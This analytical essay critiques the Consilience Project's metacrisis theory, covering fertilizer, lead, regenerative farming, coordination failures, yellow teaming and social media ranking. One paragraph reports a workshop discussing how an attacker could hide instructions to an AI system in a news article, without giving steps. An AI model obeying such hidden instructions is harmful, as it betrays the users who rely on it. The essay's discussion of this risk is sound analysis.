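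Even a correct total for 2019 would cover far more than petrol. Lead from old petrol remains in soil and dust, and Chen and colleagues report that it supplies about 30% to 40% of the lead in London's airborne particles but only 4% to 9% in India's. Other lead comes from coal, paint, contaminated spices and above all batteries, which take about 85% of the lead produced today. Recycling those batteries closes a material loop, as Schmachtenberger recommends, but it is safe only if the lead is contained, and informal recycling sites in poorer countries expose somewhere between 6 million and 16.8 million people to lead.

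### Fertilizer and its remote effects

The Project's longest example is the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertilizer from nitrogen in the air. The chemist Fritz Haber achieved this in 1909, and Carl Bosch had scaled it up for industry by 1913. The Project credits the process with largely freeing humanity from famine and making food cheaper and farmland more productive. It says that almost two-fifths of the people now alive would not exist without the process, and that nearly half the nitrogen in human bodies comes from it.

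It then lists more than thirty side effects and admits that their causal links to the process vary. They vary enough to affect the argument.

| Link to fertilizer | Examples from the Project's list | What connects them |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Dead zones in coastal water; nitrate in drinking water; ammonia in the air; greenhouse gases | Nitrogen that crops don't absorb, and emissions from making and using fertilizer |
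| Through modern farming | Lost crop varieties; overuse of groundwater; more pesticides | Fertilizer made high-yield farming possible, but farmers and governments also chose particular seeds, pumps and chemicals |
| Remote | City living; genetically modified crops; clearing of the Amazon | Fertilizer supported growth in population and wealth, which had many other causes |

The direct effects of synthetic nitrogen fertilizer are serious. The Project attributes about 2% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions to its supply chain. The argument that fertilizer also harms the Amazon is weaker. The Project reasons that fertilizer increased the population, a larger population wanted affordable beef, and the demand for beef led ranchers to clear the forest, which affects rainfall across the continent. The study it cites, on how deforestation could disrupt the South American monsoon, supports only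 the link between clearing forest and rainfall. Land laws, roads, cattle prices and changing diets also affect how much forest ranchers clear. Brazil cut deforestation in the Amazon by more than two-thirds between 2004 and 2012 without giving up fertilizer.

Fertilizer may also have saved forests elsewhere, because without it farmers would need more land to grow the same amount of food. The Project replies in an endnote that this assumes the same population, whereas a world without synthetic nitrogen would have had fewer people. That is probably true, but it makes the case against Haber-Bosch harder to state, because the comparison is then with a world in which billions of people were never born, and the Project itself says that their hopes are as valid as anyone else's. The reply also doesn't help with the present choice, since the eight billion people alive now need to eat.

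The Project never weighs the harms against these benefits, even though its milder test of progress requires it. For part of that comparison, the 2011 European Nitrogen Assessment estimated that nitrogen pollution, including pollution from burning fuel, did between €70 billion and €320 billion of damage a year in the European Union. Damage on that scale is a strong reason to use less nitrogen where farmers apply too much, but it doesn't show that the world would be better off without the process.

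### Whether better technology solves the problem

The Project holds that inventions cause unforeseen harm "more often than not", and cites lead, asbestos, thalidomide, the pesticide DDT and the painkiller Vioxx as evidence. These examples are famous because of the harm they caused. To find out how often inventions do more harm than good, a researcher would need to choose a sample without regard to outcome and count benefits, such as the lives DDT saved from malaria.

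*Most Externalities are Solved with Technology, Not Coordination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the opposite lesson from history. Pittsburgh's air cleared mainly because natural gas and diesel trains replaced coal. A 1941 smoke law helped less, because it was not enforced until 1947 and industry won concessions. Even with perfect cooperation, the city in 1905 would have had to choose between dirty air and too little energy, and new technology removed that choice. The post also counts Haber's process as a solution, because it ended farmers' dependence on exhausted soils and dwindling deposits of guano, bird droppings used as fertilizer.

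A commenter on the post pointed out that the word "most" in its title goes beyond the evidence. Others replied that solar panels became cheap after decades of public subsidy, and that replacing CFCs took political action as well as substitutes. The post itself gives leaded petrol as a counterexample. Catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust, can't work with leaded fuel, but carmakers fitted them because governments had set emissions limits.

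Another of its examples partly supports the Project's claim that many solutions create the next problem. Cars rid Manhattan of the manure from 130,000 horses but polluted the air with lead. Cities later removed the lead without bringing back the horses. The Project's examples don't show whether a chain of solutions leaves people better off, which depends on how large each new problem is and how long it lasts.

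### Farming without synthetic fertilizer

The Project's alternative is regenerative agriculture, which aims to rebuild the soil. Farmers plant cover crops, rotate what they grow, add compost, and combine trees or grazing animals with crops. As the soil improves, farmers should need less synthetic fertilizer and pesticide, and rivers and the people who eat the food should benefit too. The Project says that the right methods depend on the place, and it agrees with critics in an endnote that regenerative agriculture has a limited effect on climate change.

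It says much less about yields. The best evidence concerns organic farming, which overlaps with regenerative farming but is stricter, since many regenerative farmers still use some synthetic fertilizer. In a 2012 review of field comparisons, Seufert, Ramankutty and Foley found that organic yields were about 25% lower on average, with a gap of 5% to 34% depending on the crop and conditions. A 2015 review by Ponisio and colleagues found an average gap of 19%, and less than half that where organic farmers rotated crops or grew several together. These comparisons may understate the gap, because some of the manure used on organic farms comes from animals whose feed was grown with synthetic nitrogen.

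Sri Lanka is the hardest case for the proposal. In spring 2021 the government banned imports of synthetic fertilizers and pesticides, partly to save foreign currency. It lifted most of the ban that November, too late for the main growing season, and the rice harvest of early 2022 was roughly a third smaller than the year before. Farmers had no time to rebuild their soil and far too little compost, so the ban tested a sudden withdrawal rather than the gradual change the Project has in mind. It does confirm the Project's remark, made about pesticides, that a technology can create a dependency that is very hard to undo.

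Farmers can reduce the damage without giving up the process. Between 2005 and 2015, about 21 million smallholders in China took part in a programme that matched fertilizer and other practices to local conditions. Cui and colleagues reported in 2018 that yields of maize, rice and wheat rose by about 11%, while nitrogen use fell by 15% to 18%.

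## Treating shared causes: the argument and the proposed remedies

Schmachtenberger concludes from his diagnosis that a civilization can last only if it removes the generator functions by design. In the short essay on Civilization Emerging, he asks for "categorical solutions", which would remove a whole class of dangers at once. He wants people to treat them as "design constraints", much as an engineer treats the load a bridge must carry. The plan depends on the premise that every human-made catastrophic risk comes from the generator functions.

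### Does every risk come from the shared causes?

A company with no rivals could still build an AI system that pursues goals its makers never intended, because nobody has a reliable way to specify a system's goals and check them. Competition makes this more likely by leaving less time for tests, but the technical problem would remain without it. A lone attacker who releases a pathogen may act from despair or religious conviction, not in response to any market incentive. Schmachtenberger could reply that rival states developed the tools such an attacker would use, but ending the rivalry now wouldn't make those tools disappear.

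The Center for Humane Technology's *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021), a podcast episode summary, lists exponential technology as a generator function in its own right. The theory would then cover the company without rivals, but the remedy would change. Ending rivalry is enough if technology only multiplies the harm that rivalry does, but if technology is itself a source of catastrophe, even a peaceful civilization would have to restrain it.

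Even if shared causes were removed, the remaining risks would matter over long periods. If the yearly risk of destruction is 1% and shared causes account for four-fifths of it, removing them lowers the yearly risk to 0.2%. The chance of surviving a century then rises from about 37% to 82%, but the chance of surviving five centuries is still only about 37%.

A cause as broad as rivalry also predicts little. Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to grow cotton, and most of the sea dried up, although Soviet cotton farms weren't competing to stay in business. A supporter of the theory can point instead to the Cold War, or to officials chasing short-term targets. But one can find such motives behind almost any disaster, so the theory rules out little unless its supporters say in advance what they expect to see where rivalry is weaker.

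Even a real shared cause may be a poor target. Ageing contributes to heart disease, cancer and dementia, but doctors treat high blood pressure because they know how to. Suppose shared causes account for 0.8 percentage points of a 1% yearly risk, and a campaign has a 2% chance of removing them. On average, the campaign lowers the risk by 0.016 points. A dependable way to halve a single risk of 0.1% lowers it by 0.05 points, about three times as much. The campaign is the better choice only if its chance of success is above about 6%.

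Schmachtenberger replies that fixing risks one at a time only gains time, although on the "Critical Factors" page of Civilization Emerging he accepts that "radical investment" might slow them individually. But his own plan needs that time. If removing the causes takes 50 years and civilization's yearly risk of collapse stays at 1%, it has about a 61% chance of lasting that long. Individual fixes that halve the yearly risk raise the chance to about 78%.

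He also warns that single fixes can backfire. In the 2021 podcast episode, he gave the examples of a campaign against elephant poaching that ignores hunger and so pushes people to hunt rarer animals, and of fact-checking that deepens polarization. These are good reasons to study each fix's side effects, which people can do without first removing a shared cause.

How much redesign is necessary depends partly on how large the economy's unpaid costs are. Schmachtenberger put the full cost of a barrel of oil at $10,000 to $1 million in a 2022 interview for *Homegrown Humans*, from Neurohacker Collective, a company he co-founded. Burning a barrel releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which does about $82 of damage at the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of $190 per tonne. Spills, other pollution and depletion add to the cost, but they would have to add more than a hundred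 times as much to reach even his lower figure. A tax could correct a cost of a few hundred dollars a barrel without the different kind of economy that a cost of $10,000 would require.

### Choice, causation and shared understanding

According to the short essay, the deeper problem is that people lack a theory of choice, meaning an ethics, as solid as science's theory of causation, so they fall back on game theory. In its 2024 essay on progress, the Consilience Project adds that science can describe what is but not what ought to be, and that people without guiding values tend to choose whatever wins. The Project uses "wisdom" to mean the ability to judge which goals are good, and says that it usually involves restraint.

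Game theory, though, is a way to work out what follows from whatever aims people have, selfish or not. Two AI developers who both want to protect humanity may still race if each trusts only itself. Philosophers have also produced many theories of ethics. People lack a way to settle disagreements between these theories, as experiments often do in science, and Schmachtenberger doesn't explain how a new philosophy would provide one.

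People also need to agree about the facts before they can cooperate. In *How to Mislead with Facts*, The Consilience Project argues that fact-checking is necessary but often insufficient, because propagandists can mislead more effectively with carefully chosen verified facts than with lies. This can happen even without bad intent, as when the Project itself gives the number of poor people without mentioning that their share of the population has fallen.

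In *Homegrown Humans*, Schmachtenberger describes how this affects politics. Nobody can examine all the evidence on vaccines, climate and policing, so people choose whom to trust, and social media shows them the most extreme members of the other side. He recalls hearing that Trump supporters at a rally thought about half of Democrats were gay, bisexual or transgender, when the true share was below 6%. Ahler and Sood found a similar but smaller error in a 2018 study. On average, Americans estimated the share at 32%, when it was about 6%.

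Better information would help people who misjudge one another's intentions. It wouldn't free competitors who understand their situation perfectly and still gain by rushing.

### The third attractor

An attractor is a state towards which a system tends to move, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. In the 2021 episode, Schmachtenberger described two for the present world. One is chaos, in which states fail to control markets and dangerous technology. The other is oppression, and his example was China's digital surveillance. He credited the post-war order, including the United Nations and mutually assured destruction, with managing the risk while there were only two superpowers. Now many states have nuclear weapons, and smaller groups can obtain other means of mass harm.

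P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis* explains that Schmachtenberger finds the choice between chaos and control so difficult because the obvious cure for chaos is to build systems of control, and dismantling those systems invites chaos. The third attractor would be a stable society that avoids both. One section of Rebel Wisdom's two-part interview *In Search of the Third Attractor*, from August 2022, is titled "Benevolent dictatorship doesn't work". According to the Center for Humane Technology, Schmachtenberger's alternative is a well-educated public that uses humane technology to govern itself.

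The central difficulty is enforcement. A body that could stop every arms race would have to inspect every laboratory and data centre and overrule the most powerful states. A tyrant would want those powers, and rivals would compete to control the body. An educated public doesn't remove the problem, because billions of people can't inspect laboratories themselves. They must appoint inspectors, who also need oversight.

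Narrower bodies are safer but weaker. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but has no army, and it couldn't stop North Korea from expelling its inspectors and building a bomb. The Montreal Protocol worked better, but it covered only one class of problem. Relying on such agreements would avoid a central tyranny, but it would mean dealing with dangers separately, which Schmachtenberger considers inadequate.

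Nielsen (2024) addresses a similar problem in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, asking how a liberal society could strongly favour protective technologies while keeping its liberal values. Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in 2002 for slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Nielsen says "strongly" rather than "absolutely" because a culture that always put safety first might harm itself in the long run. He also defends imperfect bans, comparing them to locks, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. The harder problem for him is deciding which technologies are protective. A missile shield, for example, seems defensive but might tempt its owner to strike first.

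### Methods for designers and regulators

The 2024 essay on progress proposes four methods. The first is prudent problem-solving, in which designers state the problem and the values at stake, then ask whether the problem needs a technical solution. (Grief, in the Project's example, may be something to live through rather than medicate.) If it does, they try to remove the cause, often by having less of something. Next they look for places where the problem doesn't arise, or for an existing technology they can reuse. They invent something new only if all this fails.

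Yellow teaming then examines the new product. A red team attacks a product to find out how it could fail. A yellow team asks what harm the product could do elsewhere, even if it works exactly as planned. Its questions include:

- What must people extract from nature to make the product, and at what cost?
- Does it give some people or groups much more power than others?
- What will users do more of, and what will they stop paying attention to?
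- How will competitors respond, and could their response start an arms race?

The team also considers every use the design allows, including those its makers don't intend. Twitter began as a service for short posts, but its design let propagandists spread messages through bots and anonymous accounts. The Project says yellow teaming could have led to "a totally different world". A team might well have foreseen the bots, but it would also have needed the authority to change the product.

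The Project wants precautionary regulation for the most dangerous technologies, such as AI and synthetic biology. Developers would have to show that a product is safe before releasing it, rather than leaving others to prove it dangerous. Regulators would consider how well people understand the technology and how it might combine with others. Since nobody can prove complete safety, they would also have to decide how much evidence is enough and weigh the harm of delaying useful products. The Project limits these delays by reserving the rule for technologies that could cause a global catastrophe.

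Synergistic design means finding one change that meets several needs. The Project's model is permaculture, a way of growing food in which a tree might provide fruit, shade, shelter from wind and a home for pollinators.

Yellow teaming and synergistic design are both forms of axiological design, which The Consilience Project set out in 2022. It contrasts this approach with three others: assuming that technology is good, assuming that it is bad, and ignoring its effect on values, which the Project calls "nihilistic design". Five propositions support the approach:

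1. People create technology in pursuit of values, and using it changes their values.
2. Each technology requires others, so technologies develop in connected groups.
3. Technology becomes a habitat that shapes bodies and habits.
4. It shifts power unpredictably and puts pressure on people to adopt it.
5. It changes which ideas people value, what they pay attention to and how they see themselves.

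The essay's example of the bathroom scale shows how hard it is to establish such effects. The Project reports a clear correlation between the availability of scales and cases of anorexia. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 067*, Stein accepted that this relationship isn't causal, since some societies have scales but much less anorexia. He argued only that the scale makes a new, numerical view of oneself possible. A designer deciding whether to sell scales needs to know more than that. The Project wants design to stay within limits such as "sanity, dignity, and justice", but people disagree about what these require, and the Project admits that it is still exploring how the approach would work when applied widely.

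### Reranking a social media feed

The Project's most concrete proposal is that social media platforms should favour posts that people on opposing sides both like. Most platforms now favour posts that provoke a reaction. The Project gives no formula, but a simple version would rank each post by the number of likes it gets from whichever group likes it less.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Likes from the first group | 90 | 55 |
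| Likes from the second group | 4 | 50 |
| Angry comments from the second group | 60 | 5 |
| Score by total reactions | 154 | 110 |
| Score by likes in the less favourable group | 4 | 50 |

The usual ranking puts Post A first, while the new one puts Post B first. X already uses a related method for Community Notes, the corrections that users write. A note appears only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

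There is some evidence that ranking affects attitudes. In a study published in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues reordered the X feeds of about 1,250 Americans for ten days. Showing people fewer hostile political posts warmed their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The effect was small, though the experiment was short. The Project's version could bury a true report of wrongdoing that one side would rather not hear.

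A platform that adopted it alone might lose users, and therefore advertising, to a more provocative rival. The Project suggests giving platforms a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in their users' interests. If the law imposed that duty on every platform, none would be at a competitive disadvantage for complying. The other methods face the same difficulty in different forms.

| Method | Why a competitor might adopt it | What discourages adoption |
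|---|---|---|
| Prudent problem-solving | It avoids spending money on needless products | A firm that decides against a product has nothing to sell |
| Yellow teaming | It finds harms that would drive customers away or lead to lawsuits | Harm to outsiders may cost the firm nothing |
| Precautionary regulation | The law binds domestic rivals too | Firms can lobby, and foreign rivals may escape the law |
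| Synergistic design | Customers or the state may pay for the extra benefits | Many of the benefits go to people who don't pay |
| Axiological design | Some buyers and employees prefer a humane product | Rivals can profit from habits that harm users |

In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews describes why outside pressure often comes late. Markets may ignore effects on third parties, courts mostly react to obvious wrongs, and legislators often want evidence of harm before they act.

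### Yellow teaming in practice

Software developers have begun to use yellow teaming. PyTorch, a widely used AI software project, published *Build Responsible AI Products with your own Yellow Teaming LLM* on its blog. The post credits the Consilience essay and explains how to turn a small language model into an assistant that generates questions for a designer about a product's consequences. The worked example is an imaginary app that turns group chats into pop songs. The assistant's output listed the spread of misinformation as a risk and included suggested features to reduce it.

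PyTorch's *Yellow Teaming on Arm* (2025) describes a workshop in Berlin led by an employee of the chip designer Arm. One participant noticed that an app suggesting recipes based on what is in a user's cupboard might reinforce a diet of pasta and ketchup. The group also discussed how an attacker could hide instructions to an AI system in a news article, which is closer to red teaming because it involves an adversary. The account reports what people noticed and enjoyed, but not whether anyone changed a real product. Arm's *Responsible AI and Yellow Teaming* (2025) invited developers to document real uses, which suggests that few such records existed.

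A related tool has been tested more carefully. *Blip* (2024) presents a system that collects and sorts news reports of harm from digital technology. In two studies with 15 researchers, participants listed more consequences, and more varied ones, with the tool than from memory or by searching online. This shows that prompts can widen people's thinking, but not that the predictions come true or that anyone acts on them.

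The difficulty of prediction seriously limits yellow teams. The US National Academies warn that forecasts of technology are usually wrong, and by a wide margin. For example, people expected the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, to be used mainly for access to distant computers. Stein likewise said that nobody can think through all the effects of a technology, giving the example of the car, which helped make America's national parks popular. Yellow teams may therefore do best with harms that resemble earlier ones, and they would need to keep checking a technology after its release.

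PyTorch presents yellow teaming as a competitive advantage. It can be one when harming users would lose the company customers or damage its reputation. But the framework is mainly concerned with harm to outsiders, which a company can discover and still profit from.

### Incentives or inner life

Other writers on the metacrisis think that incentives are not the deepest cause. The overview *Metacrisis* describes a 2023 debate in which Schmachtenberger, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist all considered psychological causes important. But Schmachtenberger doubted that education in wisdom, or a better balance between the brain's hemispheres, could succeed on a large scale while competition worked against it.

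Rufus Pollock and Rosie Bell take the opposite view in their 2025 white paper *From Polycrisis to Metacrisis*. They trace the climate crisis and runaway AI to modern beliefs that humans are separate from nature, that people are rational individuals, and that material progress will continue. Stein is also closer to this view. In a 2024 book written with Marc Gafni and Ken Wilber under a shared pseudonym, he blames a "global intimacy disorder", in which people treat nature and one another as mere instruments. In its 2024 essay, the Project combines the two accounts. It blames perverse incentives, but also says that people with unmet childhood needs for love and security pursue money and status without noticing the harm.

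In the earlier example of two AI developers, a change in values makes care the better choice, whatever the other does, only if each developer gives the rival's payoff more than half the weight they give their own. That change also has to reach every developer strong enough to win the race. A penalty of more than 1 for rushing makes care the better choice even for completely selfish developers.

But people have to vote for penalties and enforce them. Jonathan Rowson, a philosopher and chess grandmaster, draws on Ostrom's work to argue that problems of cooperation have emotional, educational and spiritual roots. A change in values among part of the public may be enough to pass a law, which can then restrain everyone else. On this account, inner change matters a great deal, but mostly because it makes such rules possible.

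### Models of linked crises

Academic work on systemic risk offers more precise causal models. Lawrence and colleagues, in *Global polycrisis* (2024), distinguish slow stresses from sudden triggers. A crisis begins when a trigger combines with existing stresses and pushes a system out of its stable state. Crises in different systems can become linked in three ways: through a shared stress, through a domino effect in which one sets off another, or through feedback in which each worsens the other.

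Only the shared stress resembles a generator function, and only loosely, since a stress such as a warming climate is easier to measure than rivalry. The other two links can join crises that have separate causes, and they call for different remedies. For example, grain reserves can stop a distant war from causing a famine, even if nobody removes the cause of the war.

Arnscheidt and colleagues, in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (2025), connect this kind of research with the study of worst-case outcomes. They argue that the structure of the global system contributes to catastrophic risk, so an analyst who studies each hazard alone will miss part of the danger. Their argument supports Schmachtenberger's complaint about treating risks as separate categories, but not his claim that a few social dynamics underlie them all.

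Effective altruists, who try to direct money and effort to where they do the most good, have raised similar doubts in an online discussion of the metacrisis. One participant was 75% confident that civilizations like the present one are not inherently self-terminating, and 85% confident that many resources already go into solving collective action problems. Another wanted proposals that pair a clear problem with a solution and a way to tell whether it works. A third thought coordination problems deserved more attention but found the remedy circular, because reforming institutions requires institutions that already work. That participant preferred to support the institutions that still work and build more like them.

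A defender of the framework answered with the example of trust, arguing that a shortage of it hinders work on inequality, nuclear weapons, climate change and AI safety, so a way to increase it would help with all of them. This claim is much narrower than the theory of generator functions, and researchers could test it by raising trust in one setting and measuring whether cooperation improves.
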